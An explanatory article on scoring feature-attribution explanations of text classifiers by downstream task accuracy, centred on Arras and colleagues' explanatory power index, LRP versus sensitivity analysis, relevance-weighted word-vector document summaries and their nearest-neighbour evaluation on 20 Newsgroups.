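# Scoring Explanations by Downstream Task Accuracy

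## What attribution scores are and how a second task can test them

Scoring by downstream task accuracy is a way to evaluate explanations of a trained machine-learning model's predictions. A researcher computes an explanation for each prediction, turns the explanations into input for another task, and scores them by how accurately a second model solves that task. The best-known version comes from text classification. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) condensed each document into a single vector, giving most weight to the words that had contributed most to a topic prediction, and then tested how well the documents could be sorted by topic using these vectors.

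### Classifiers and attribution scores

A classifier computes a number, the class score, for each of several classes and predicts the class with the highest score. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) uses the two-word text "great food" as an example. Suppose a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative gives this text a score of 2.3 for positive and −1.1 for negative, and so predicts positive. Many classifiers also turn class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Here that gives positive a probability of about 97 per cent. None of these numbers measures how much "great" and "food" each contributed to the prediction.

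An explanation method supplies that breakdown. Poerner and colleagues define it as a function φ(*t*, *k*, *X*) that assigns a real number to each position *t* in a text *X*, with respect to a target class *k*. This number is the attribution score, or relevance, of the word at that position. For the text "great food" and the target class positive, we would expect "great" to score higher than "food", for example 2.0 against 0.3.

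In this invented case, the two scores add up to the class score of 2.3. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Arras and colleagues extended to text, is designed to produce scores that add up this way. It passes the class score back through the network's layers to the input, keeping the total constant. Its scores can be positive or negative, so a word such as "bland" could receive a negative score as evidence against the class. Sensitivity analysis instead squares the gradient of the class score, which measures how steeply the score would change if the input changed slightly. Because squares are never negative, its scores don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Two methods can therefore give quite different scores to the same words in the same prediction.

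Attribution scores can apply to the pixels of an image, the columns of a table or the nodes of a graph, as well as to text. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, describes these cases.

### Why the scores are hard to check

A prediction is easy to check when the data has labels, such as whether a review is positive, but attribution scores have no such label. Davis, Glenski and colleagues point out in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) that a "correct" explanation of a model is not generally available, so there is nothing to measure an error against. People cannot readily produce one either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that anyone who understood a model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not have needed the explanation.

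Even complete knowledge of how a model works may not determine the correct attribution scores. For example, a model might output 1 for any text containing both "great" and "food", and 0 for everything else. Deleting either word from such a text changes the output from 1 to 0, so one could argue that each word deserves a score of 1. One could also argue that the scores should add up to the output, in which case each word gets a half.

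Theorists have tried to narrow the choice of method by setting out axioms that every method should satisfy. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed two, found that most known methods violated them, and designed a new method that satisfies both. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think such axioms are often too restrictive. They instead define attributions for indicator functions, simple models that output 1 for some inputs and 0 for the rest, and build up to larger models. Different choices of attribution for the indicator functions lead to several existing methods. This suggests that at least some of the disagreement between methods is about definitions, which measurement can't resolve.

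Looking at the highlighted words is a limited way to judge an explanation. Poerner and colleagues describe a post from 20 newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts used for topic classification. The post's author has the surname Kolstad, which occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in the electronics group, so a classifier probably learns the name as a sign of electronics. LRP marked "Kolstad" as relevant, but the human annotator, who was marking words to do with electronics, did not. Scoring LRP against the annotator would lower its score for what was very likely a correct finding. As Dembinsky and colleagues note, a person who sees an odd explanation cannot tell whether the method or the model has failed. A sensible-looking explanation is not much more reliable, since both may have failed at once.

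Researchers can get around parts of this problem, for example by deleting high-scoring words or building data for which they know the answer in advance. They can also use a second task, though they need some care in interpreting what it measures.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which much of the earlier literature conflated. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because any explanation simplifies the model and will misrepresent it on some inputs. One can add a third property, usefulness, which is how much better a person or another system performs a task with the explanation than without it.

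Jacovi and Goldberg also give an invented case in which explanations are very useful but entirely unfaithful. A system highlights words in a text to explain a classifier's output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. If the classifier is right on 80 texts out of 100, a user who sees only the outputs and accepts them all makes 20 mistakes. A user who also sees the highlighting will soon find the punctuation unconvincing and reject those outputs, and may make no mistakes at all. The explanations are still unfaithful, because the system picked every highlighted token at random. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the case is extreme, but any correlation between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve the user's results.

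A real classifier shows the opposite combination. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a model that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The explanation makes no sense as a guide to recognising posts about atheism, but it appears to describe the model accurately. It was useful because it exposed a fault in the data that was not apparent from the accuracy figure.

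An explanation's usefulness has to be measured by how well users perform the task, because their own reports of whether it helped can differ from their performance. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people rated one of two decision-support systems as more helpful and trusted it more, yet performed significantly better with the other.

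### Evaluation with and without people

Evaluations also differ in who takes part. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a division that most later reviews have adopted in some form:

| Kind of evaluation | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the job in question | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations |
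| Human-grounded | Often lay people | A simplified task | Participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal measure stands in for quality | A researcher compares how sparse two explanations are |

Evaluations higher in the table take more resources and are closer to the eventual use. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, reports that application-grounded evaluation is rare in its field because it takes so much time and must be designed afresh for each application. Functionally grounded evaluation avoids these problems but requires somebody to choose the formal measure, which the survey describes as very challenging for explanations that score the parts of an input. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard such measures as most appropriate once experiments with people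 have validated the kind of model or explanation in question.

Some evidence supports this caution. Schuff and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations from ten question-answering systems on a public leaderboard and found that the automatic scores correlated poorly with the ratings. Those scores mostly measured overlap with explanations that human annotators had chosen, so the finding does not carry over directly to the accuracy of a second model. Still, it is unwise to assume that an automatic score tracks how much an explanation helps people.

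### From a second person to a second model

Davis and colleagues describe how to measure an explanation's usefulness with people. All participants perform the same task with access to the model's output, and a randomly chosen group also receives the explanation. The difference in performance between the groups is the benefit of the explanation. They cite a study that roughly followed this plan, in which participants had to name the species of a tree from a picture of one leaf. People who saw only the model's output did about as well as the model, which suggests that they were accepting its answers. People who also saw explanations did better than both the model and the first group.

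Replacing the participants with a second model makes the experiment cheap and repeatable, and moves it from the top of Doshi-Velez and Kim's division to the bottom, functionally grounded evaluation. Poerner and colleagues identify a class of functionally grounded tests in which a second model receives inputs that an explanation method has produced or altered, and its performance serves as a proxy for the method's quality. They give three examples. Arras and colleagues classified document summary vectors, which are sums of word vectors weighted by attribution scores. Murdoch and Szlam (2017) built a rule-based classifier from the phrases that an explanation method scored highest. Denil and colleagues (2015) cut documents down to their highest-scoring sentences and had the original model classify the shortened documents.

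All three tests have the same four parts in the same order, though they look different. First, the explained model makes predictions. Next, the explanation method assigns scores to the parts of each input. A feature-construction step then turns the scores, usually together with the original input, into features for a second classifier. Finally, that classifier performs the second task, and the researcher records its accuracy.

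| Test | Explained model | Explanation method | Feature construction | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arras and colleagues | Convolutional neural network | LRP or sensitivity analysis | Weighted sum of word vectors | Nearest-neighbour vote |
| Murdoch and Szlam | Recurrent neural network (LSTM) | Decomposition of the network's memory cell | Selection of the most relevant phrases | Set of rules |
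| Denil and colleagues | Convolutional neural network | Gradient multiplied by the word vector | Selection of the most relevant sentences | The explained model itself |

The second task's accuracy depends on the explained model, the explanation method, the feature construction and the second classifier. To compare two explanation methods, a researcher therefore has to change only the method and keep the other three fixed. If another part changes too, the researcher can't tell which change affected the accuracy.

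The result most directly measures how useful an explanation is to a machine. Jacovi and Goldberg aimed their warning at tests with human users, but the invented highlighting system does not depend on the user being human. A second classifier could learn that highlighted punctuation goes with errors at least as easily as a person could. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using human labels to test for faithfulness, because explanations of wrong predictions should be as open to evaluation as explanations of right ones. Many second tasks use such labels. An explanation that faithfully exposed a model's mistake might then lower the second classifier's accuracy, which is a reason to be careful about reading that accuracy as a measure of faithfulness.

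### How nearest-neighbour voting works

The second classifier in the best-known test is a nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the simplest kinds. It starts from a set of items whose classes are known, each represented by a vector, a list of numbers giving its position in a space. To classify a new item, it measures the distance from that item's vector to the vector of every labelled item, then predicts the most common class among the *k* closest.

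Suppose that documents have only two coordinates and that a new document lies at (2, 2). Five labelled documents are available:

| Labelled document | Class | Distance from the new document |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | Electronics | 1.0 |
| (3, 3) | Medicine | 1.4 |
| (0, 2) | Electronics | 2.0 |
| (5, 2) | Medicine | 3.0 |
| (2, 6) | Medicine | 4.0 |

With *k* = 3, the vote is two to one for electronics. With *k* = 5, all five labelled documents vote and medicine wins three to two, so changing the number of neighbours can change the answer even when the vectors stay the same. The accuracy is the fraction of correct votes over many documents of known class.

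A nearest-neighbour vote has no weights to adjust. It uses the distances as they are, so it succeeds only where documents of the same class already lie close together. A neural network given the same features could learn to scale up informative coordinates and discard uninformative ones, so it might reach high accuracy even from poor features.

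## Turning attribution scores into document vectors

A nearest-neighbour classifier needs every document to be a single vector with the same number of coordinates. An explanation method returns a score for each word, so longer documents have more scores. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, solved this by adding up the word vectors, each weighted by its word's score. That workshop paper used the resulting vectors mainly to draw maps of a document collection. The longer 2017 journal article built document vectors the same way, but also explained a second model and added the nearest-neighbour test.

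### From words to a class score

The process starts with word2vec, which learns a vector for each word from a large amount of unlabelled text. The variant that Arras and colleagues describe averages the vectors of the words around a gap and adjusts them until the average predicts the missing word well. Words that occur in similar surroundings, such as "rocket" and "spacecraft", therefore get similar vectors. The researchers used pretrained vectors with 300 coordinates and kept them fixed while training their classifier. They also removed the header, punctuation and numbers from each newsgroup post and cut the text off after 400 words. A post that reaches this limit becomes a 300 by 400 table, where x_{i,t} is coordinate *i* of the vector for the word at position *t*.

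The main classifier is a convolutional neural network with 800 filters. Each filter covers two neighbouring words, multiplies their 600 coordinates by 600 weights, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. A negative result becomes zero, an operation known as ReLU. The filter repeats this calculation at every position in the text, and a max-pooling layer keeps only its largest result. The network then computes a score for each of the twenty topics as a weighted sum of the 800 maxima, plus another bias. The article also covers networks whose filters are one or three words wide.

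LRP starts from the target class's score rather than its softmax probability, which also depends on the scores of the other nineteen topics.

### How LRP passes the score back

At the top of the network, LRP sets the relevance of the target class equal to its score and the relevance of every other class to zero. It then moves down one layer at a time. Suppose that neuron *j* has *n* inputs with values x_i and weights w_ij, and a bias b_j. The contribution of input *i* is z_ij = x_i·w_ij + b_j/n, and the contributions add up to z_j. If the neuron has relevance R_j, input *i* receives

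R_{i←j} = R_j · (z_ij + s_j/n) / (z_j + s_j)

where s_j is 0.01 if z_j is zero or positive, and −0.01 if it is negative. An input that feeds several neurons adds up what it receives from all of them.

For example, if a neuron has relevance 4 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, then without the small term s_j the inputs receive 4 × 3/2 = 6 and 4 × (−1)/2 = −2, which again add up to 4. The term s_j matters when the contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3 and −2.99, the inputs receive 1,200 and −1,196 without s_j. With it they receive 601 and −597, which are still large but about half the size.

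The shares in the formula add up to one, so every layer has the same total relevance as the layer above it, a property LRP researchers call conservation.

Max-pooling layers need a different rule because only one of the pooled values affected the output. LRP gives that value all the relevance, so the rule is called "winner-take-all". If a filter produced 0.2, 1.7 and 0.9 at three positions, all its relevance goes to the two words at the position with 1.7. A word outside every filter's best position gets exactly zero relevance. Arras and colleagues credit this layer for their network's sparse explanations, which concentrate on a few meaningful words.

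Conservation does not determine the scores by itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP as a set of constraints that several procedures could satisfy, and gave an example of an unsatisfactory one. A linear model with two classes shows the problem. It has no bias, its weights are (2, −1) for class A and (−1, 2) for class B, and its input is a text of two words with the vectors (1, 1) and (2, 1). To get a class score, it multiplies each coordinate by the weight for that class and adds everything up:

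| Word | Contributions to A | Total for A | Contributions to B | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 and −1 | 1 | −1 and 2 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 4 and −1 | 3 | −2 and 2 | 0 |
| Whole text | | 4 | | 1 |

The model predicts A. Apart from the small stabilising term, the LRP rule sets each coordinate's relevance to its contribution to A. Bach and colleagues reject a procedure that would divide the score of 4 in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, giving the four coordinates 1, 0.5, 2 and 0.5. These values also add up to 4, but the second coordinate would appear to be evidence for A when it lowered the score.

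Later versions of LRP differ in smaller ways that still affect the total. The formula above divides each bias equally among the inputs. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, use a rule that assigns a share of the relevance to the bias itself, so the input scores add up exactly to the class score only in a model without biases. Some transformers, the type of model behind current language models, add a vector for a word's position to the vector for the word itself. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that conservation fails if one ignores the relevance of these position vectors. Anyone who repeated the construction with such a model would have to decide what to do with that relevance.

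### How sensitivity analysis differs

For a single coordinate, the score from sensitivity analysis (SA) is

R_{i,t} = (∂f/∂x_{i,t})²

Here *f* is the score of the target class. The attribution scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, which is not directly related to how much evidence the text contains for the class. In the toy model, the gradient for class A is (2, −1) at both words, so SA gives both words the coordinate scores (4, 1), even though one word contributed three times as much to the class A score as the other.

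The two methods are more closely related than their definitions suggest. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that a common form of LRP is equivalent to multiplying each input by a modified gradient. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) notes that in a network with ReLU, the modified gradient is the ordinary one. The version in the document-vector work differs slightly because it distributes the biases. Roughly, then, LRP multiplies the gradient by the input, while SA squares the gradient.

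LRP and SA can differ in both the sign of their scores and the ranking of words. In one post about space, LRP gave the word "ride" strongly negative scores for topics other than motorcycles, while SA gave it small positive ones. Arras and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,165 test posts about space, medicine and computer graphics. The methods agreed on the most relevant word in 81.9 per cent of the posts, but on the top two words in only 42.6 per cent and on the top four in 4.0 per cent. A document vector draws on all the words in a post, so it can differ considerably between the methods even where they agree on the top word.

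### Two ways of weighting the word vectors

Both methods produce a score R_{i,t} for every coordinate of every word. The word-level construction first adds these up to get one relevance for each word, and then uses it to weight the whole word vector:

R_t = Σ_i R_{i,t}

d_i = Σ_t R_t·x_{i,t}

The element-wise construction skips the first step and multiplies each coordinate by its own score:

d_i = Σ_t R_{i,t}·x_{i,t}

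Either way, the document summary vector *d* has 300 coordinates, however long the post is. Arras and colleagues compute the scores for the class the model predicted rather than the true class, so they need no labels to build *d*.

In the toy model, LRP gives the words relevances of 1 and 3. The word-level vector is therefore 1 × (1, 1) + 3 × (2, 1) = (7, 4). For the element-wise vector, the first coordinate is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 and the second is −1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = −2. The researchers scale all document vectors to length 1 before they use them, so only the direction matters:

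| Weighting | Weight of (1, 1) | Weight of (2, 1) | Document vector | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted mean | ½ | ½ | (1.5, 1) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| SA, word-level | 5 | 5 | (15, 10) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| SA, element-wise | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | (12, 2) | (0.99, 0.16) |
| LRP, word-level | 1 | 3 | (7, 4) | (0.87, 0.50) |
| LRP, element-wise | (2, −1) | (4, −1) | (10, −2) | (0.98, −0.20) |

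For a linear model that applies the same weights at every position, word-level SA gives a document vector with the same direction as the unweighted mean, because the gradient is the same for every word. In the convolutional network, the gradients vary because some words lie in the best position for many filters and others in none.

The element-wise LRP vector has a negative second coordinate, even though both words have positive relevance and a positive second coordinate. No set of positive word weights could produce that. It happens because LRP's score already includes the coordinate's value as a factor, and the construction multiplies by that value again. Each coordinate of the document vector is therefore the class weight times a sum of squares, here 2 × (1 + 4) and −1 × (1 + 1), so it always has the same sign as the weight.

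Arras and colleagues argue that the element-wise version helps with words that have several meanings. Word2vec uses the same vector for "bank" whether the text is about rivers or money. Word-level weighting changes only the vector's length, so it cannot separate the meanings. Element-wise weighting can strengthen the coordinates that counted towards the prediction and weaken the rest. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately on ambiguous words.

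The size of the scores matters as well as their order. In the workshop paper, Arras and colleagues tried a variant of SA that weights each word by the length of its gradient instead of the squared length. Two words with gradients of length 1 and 3 then get weights in the ratio 1 to 3, not 1 to 9. The ranking of the words stays the same, so an experiment that deletes words in order of relevance would give identical results. But the map of the documents changed, and some clusters overlapped.

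These maps reduce the 300 coordinates to two. With element-wise LRP, posts formed clearly separate clusters by broad topic. Word-level weighting gave looser clusters, and equal weights produced no such pattern. However, the maps leave out most of the information in the vectors, and judging clusters by eye is subjective, so the later article measures nearest-neighbour accuracy using all 300 coordinates.

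### The support vector machine and the baselines

The second explained model in the 2017 article is a linear support vector machine (SVM). It doesn't use word2vec. Its input has one entry for each of the 70,631 words in the training vocabulary, and each entry is a TFIDF score, which is high for words that are frequent in the document but rare in the collection. Arras and colleagues multiply the number of times a word occurs in the document by

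1 + log((1 + N) / (1 + n_w))

where *N* is the number of training documents and n_w is the number that contain the word. With 11,314 training documents, a word that occurs in all of them gets a factor of 1. A word that occurs in ten gets a factor of about 7.9, if the logarithm is natural.

For this model, the LRP relevance of a word is its weight for the target class times its input value, plus an equal share of the bias. The SA relevance is the squared weight, which is the same in every document. The document summary vector is the list of these relevances, with a zero for each word that the document does not contain. It has 70,631 entries, most of them zero. It is not a sum of word vectors, and "rocket" and "spacecraft" are as far apart in this space as "rocket" and "penicillin". Words that never occurred in training, such as "weightlessness", have no entry. The network can still give "weightlessness"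 a high relevance because the word's word2vec vector resembles those of words that did occur.

Two baselines show how much of the result comes from the word representation alone. The uniform baseline weights all words equally, so a document's vector is the mean of its word vectors in the word2vec space and a list of ones and zeros in the SVM's space. The TFIDF baseline weights each word vector by the logarithmic factor above in the word2vec space and uses the full TFIDF scores in the SVM's space. Neither baseline uses a classifier or a target class, so a document's vector does not depend on what a model predicts for it.

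### Why word vectors can be added

The sum of word2vec vectors can be meaningful. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) added the vectors for "Vietnam" and "capital" and found that the closest vector to the sum was the one for "Hanoi". For "Russian" and "river", "Volga River" was the second closest.

They explain this by how the vectors are trained. A softmax turns a word's vector into the probability of each other word appearing near it. Because the softmax raises *e* to the power of its inputs, adding two vectors corresponds to multiplying two sets of probabilities, so a word does well only if it fits with both. Suppose that "Volga" has a probability of 0.01 near "Russian" and 0.01 near "river", while "ballet" has 0.02 near "Russian" and 0.001 near "river". The products are 0.0001 and 0.00002, so the sum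 of the vectors favours "Volga" five to one. Their argument concerns a variant of word2vec that predicts the surrounding words from a word. The variant that predicts a word from its surroundings already averages vectors during training, but over a few neighbouring words rather than a whole post.

By the same reasoning, a word with a relevance of 3 counts as if it occurred three times, and a word with negative relevance pushes the document vector away from the words it usually appears with. This holds only for the word-level construction, where each word has a single weight. Element-wise weighting scales the coordinates by different amounts, and nothing in word2vec's training implies that the result still behaves like a word vector. Arras and colleagues describe both kinds of document vector as lying in the same semantic space as the word vectors, but the case for this is weaker for the element-wise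 kind.

Averaging also loses the identities of individual words, and words with little meaning can outweigh essential ones, as Aldarmaki (2018) points out in *Evaluation of Unsupervised Compositional Representations*. Relevance weights address the second problem, since a good explanation should give "the" and "of" little weight. They do not help with phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "Air Canada", the airline. Mikolov and colleagues had to treat such phrases as single words to represent them properly.

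Addition also ignores order, so "the cat chased the mouse" and "the mouse chased the cat" have the same unweighted sum. Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, measured what survives. They generated sentences in which word choice gave almost no clue to the answer, turned each into a vector, and trained a small neural network to answer yes-or-no questions from the vector. Guessing would be right about half the time. They compared averaged word2vec vectors with four models that process words in sequence:

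| Question about the sentence | Averaged word vectors | Best of the four sequence models |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contain this verb? | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Does it contain both this noun and this verb? | 97.1% | 88.1% |
| Does the noun come before the verb? | 55.0% | 93.2% |
| Is the noun the one performing the action? | 51.3% | 63.7% |
| Is the verb free of negation? | 50.9% | 99.0% |

The average preserves which words are present better than any of the other models, but it preserves almost nothing about how those words relate. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the 55.0 per cent score for word order to a slight bias in their sentences.

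Relevance weighting can recover some of the word-order information that an unweighted average loses, because the explained model processes the words in their original order. A two-word filter can respond differently to "not good" and "very good". For the class "positive review", "good" might then get negative relevance in the first text and positive relevance in the second, so the document vectors would differ. The weighting can recover only the order information that the model uses. If the model has filters one word wide followed by max-pooling, rearranging a text changes neither the class score nor the relevance of any word, and the document vector stays the same.

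Losing word order probably matters little for sorting newsgroup posts by topic, because the SVM doesn't use word order either and classified the posts about as accurately as the networks did. A second task that depended on who did what to whom, or on whether something happened at all, would be much harder for these vectors, even with faultless attribution scores.

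## Scoring the vectors with a nearest-neighbour classifier

Arras and colleagues classify the document vectors by their nearest neighbours to measure how well the vectors separate topics. They call the resulting score the explanatory power index (EPI).

### How to calculate the index

The calculation uses only test documents, which played no part in training the explained model. It goes as follows:

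1. Let the explained model predict a class for every test document, and compute the attribution scores for that class.
2. Build each document summary vector and scale it to length 1.
3. Split the vectors at random into two halves. Classify each vector in one half by a vote among its *K* nearest neighbours in the other half, using the neighbours' true topics. Record the accuracy for several values of *K*.
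4. Repeat the third step for ten random splits, and average the ten accuracies for each *K*.
5. Report the highest average.

In symbols,

EPI = max_K (1/10) Σ_s A_s(K)

where A_s(K) is the accuracy on split *s* with *K* neighbours. The classifier measures Euclidean (straight-line) distance and gives every neighbour one vote, however near or far it is.

Averaging over the splits before taking the maximum over *K* inflates the index less by chance than choosing the best *K* separately for each split. Suppose there are only two splits, with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.81 for *K* = 5, and 0.82 and 0.78 for *K* = 10. The averages are 0.805 and 0.800, so the index is 0.805. Choosing the best *K* for each split would give (0.82 + 0.81)/2 = 0.815.

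### Why deletion curves cannot compare models

A common alternative is to delete the highest-scoring words from each document and record how quickly the model's accuracy falls. Arras and colleagues also ran this test, deleting up to 50 words from each of the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words. Accuracy fell faster with LRP's ranking of the words than with SA's. The comparison is reasonable because both rankings apply to the same network.

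Comparing two models this way is harder because deleting a word changes their inputs differently. For the convolutional network, the researchers replaced the word's vector with zeros, which leaves a gap between the words on either side. Deleting a word from the SVM's input removes an entry from a long list without leaving a gap.

When Arras and colleagues deleted the most relevant words, accuracy fell more steeply for convolutional networks with filters two or three words wide than for the network with one-word filters. They think this is probably because deleting a word also obscures the meaning of its neighbours. If so, the steeper drop reflects the width of the filters and is not evidence that networks with wider filters have better explanations.

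They argue that passing the shortened documents to a separate classifier wouldn't necessarily help, since missing words may affect classifiers in very different ways. The EPI avoids this problem because it doesn't delete any words. They define one model as more explainable than another if its word relevances are more helpful for a task that depends on meaning, such as classifying document summary vectors.

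### Results on 20 Newsgroups

The experiment used a version of 20 Newsgroups with 11,314 training posts and 7,532 test posts from different periods. The posts are spread evenly over twenty topics, so guessing would be right about 5 per cent of the time. Arras and colleagues removed 25 test posts that had at most one word after preprocessing, leaving 7,507, or about 3,750 in each half of a split.

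They explained four models: the SVM and three convolutional networks, CNN1, CNN2 and CNN3, whose filters are one, two and three words wide. All four classified about 80 per cent of the test posts correctly. The networks' scores are below, with the standard deviation over the ten splits and the best *K* in brackets:

| Weighting | CNN1 | CNN2 | CNN3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, element-wise | 0.8045 ± 0.0044 (10) | 0.8076 ± 0.0041 (10) | 0.8034 ± 0.0039 (13) |
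| SA, element-wise | 0.7924 ± 0.0052 (9) | 0.7993 ± 0.0045 (9) | 0.7931 ± 0.0048 (10) |
| LRP, word-level | 0.7792 ± 0.0047 (8) | 0.7847 ± 0.0043 (8) | 0.7793 ± 0.0037 (7) |
| SA, word-level | 0.7773 ± 0.0041 (6) | 0.7767 ± 0.0053 (8) | 0.7739 ± 0.0054 (6) |

The SVM and the baselines scored as follows:

| Document vectors | Coordinates | EPI | Best *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, LRP | 70,631 | 0.7978 ± 0.0048 | 14 |
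| SVM, SA | 70,631 | 0.7837 ± 0.0047 | 17 |
| Word list, TFIDF | 70,631 | 0.7592 ± 0.0039 | 1 |
| Word list, uniform | 70,631 | 0.6669 ± 0.0061 | 1 |
| Word2vec, TFIDF | 300 | 0.6816 ± 0.0044 | 1 |
| Word2vec, uniform | 300 | 0.6208 ± 0.0052 | 1 |

The largest gaps are between attribution scores and the baselines. Element-wise LRP for CNN2 beats the TFIDF weighting of the same word vectors by 0.1260 in accuracy, or about 470 more correctly classified posts in each half. For the SVM, LRP beats TFIDF by only 0.0386, largely because TFIDF does much better in the SVM's space than in the word2vec space. The baselines don't use the explained model, so these gaps include what the model learned as well as the effect of the explanation.

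LRP scores higher than SA in all seven comparisons, but some of the differences are small. For CNN2 with element-wise weighting, the difference is 0.0083, or about 31 posts. For CNN1 with word-level weighting, it is 0.0019, or about seven posts.

How the scores are applied to the word vectors matters more than the explanation method. For all three networks, SA with element-wise weighting beats LRP with word-level weighting, so someone who compared these two versions would rank the methods in the wrong order.

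The comparison between the network and the SVM also depends on whether CNN2's vectors are element-wise or word-level. CNN2 leads the SVM by 0.0098 with element-wise vectors but trails it by 0.0131 with word-level vectors. The SVM has one coordinate per word, so it has no separate versions of its own. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network has greater explanatory power, but word-level vectors alone would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

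### What the significance tests cover

The ten accuracies behind each score are not independent, because every split uses the same 7,507 posts. An ordinary t-test treats them as independent and so makes differences look more certain than they are. Arras and colleagues used a corrected version from Nadeau and Bengio's *Inference for the Generalization Error*.

A t-test divides the mean difference between two methods by an estimate of its standard error. With *n* splits and a variance of S² between the differences, the ordinary test takes the variance of the mean to be S²/n. The correction, as *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) states it, replaces this with

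(1/n + q)·S²

where *q* is the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. In the nearest-neighbour test, the labelled half serves as the training set, so *q* is 1. With ten splits, the factor in front of S² is therefore 1.1 where the ordinary test would have 0.1, and the standard error is about 3.3 times as large.

This kind of correction can change the conclusion. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, gives an example with 50 differences from ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on a tenth of the data each time. The mean difference is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.040. The ordinary test gives *t* = 4.42 and a p-value of 0.000055. The corrected test gives *t* = 1.73 and a p-value of 0.091, which most researchers would not call significant.

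Arras and colleagues report three results from the corrected test:

| Comparison | Difference in EPI | Significant at |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise LRP for CNN2 against TFIDF on word2vec | 0.1260 | 0.05 |
| LRP for the SVM against TFIDF on the word list | 0.0386 | 0.05 |
| Element-wise LRP for CNN2 against LRP for the SVM | 0.0098 | 0.10 |

Element-wise LRP for CNN1 and CNN3 also beat TFIDF at the 0.05 level. The researchers report no test of LRP against SA, so the evidence for LRP over SA is that all seven differences are in the same direction. Those differences are not independent, since they come from the same posts and partly from the same models.

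The published standard deviations give a rough idea of how uncertain CNN2's lead over the SVM is. If the two scores varied independently from split to split, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.0063, which would give an ordinary *t* of 4.9 and a corrected *t* of 1.5. A two-sided test with ten splits requires 1.83 for the 0.10 level and 2.26 for the 0.05 level, so the corrected value would fall short of both. The lead did reach the 0.10 level, which suggests that the two scores tended to rise and fall together or that the test was one-sided.

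More splits would hardly help, since using 100 would only lower the factor from 1.1 to 1.01, and it can never go below 1. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) explains why by separating the variance into split noise, from how the data happen to be divided, and sampling variance, from which data the researcher happened to collect. Averaging over many splits removes only the split noise. To reduce the sampling variance, Arras and colleagues would have needed more posts.

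The test also leaves out two kinds of uncertainty. First, each explained model was trained only once, so the splits change only which posts serve as labelled neighbours. A CNN2 trained from a different random starting point would have somewhat different attribution scores and a different EPI. The three networks differ by up to 0.0042 with element-wise LRP, almost half of CNN2's lead over the SVM. Second, CNN2's 0.8076 is the highest of twelve network scores, whereas the SVM's 0.7978 is the higher of two, so the networks had more chances to get a high score by luck. For both reasons, the 0.10 level probably overstates how well the experiment supports a general advantage for convolutional networks.

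### Choosing the number of neighbours

A small *K* makes the vote sensitive to individual unusual neighbours. A large *K* reduces that noise but blurs the boundaries between classes, as *Supervised learning Methods for Bangla Web Document Categorization* (2014) notes. The best *K* depends on the data, and in this experiment it also depended strongly on the weighting. All four baselines did best with a single neighbour, while the attribution vectors did best with 6 to 17.

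One plausible explanation is that posts on different topics have similar baseline vectors, so only a very close match, perhaps a reply in the same discussion, reliably indicates a post's topic. Further neighbours then add more wrong votes than right ones. If attribution vectors form tighter groups by topic, the extra neighbours mostly share the right topic and can outvote the few that don't.

Fixing *K* in advance would favour one side. With *K* = 1, the baselines would keep their full scores and every attribution method would lose something. With *K* = 10, the opposite would happen, and the gap between the attribution methods and the baselines would grow. Letting each method use its best *K* is fairer in this respect, and it probably doesn't affect the main ranking, since Arras and colleagues plotted accuracy against *K* and found element-wise LRP consistently above the baselines.

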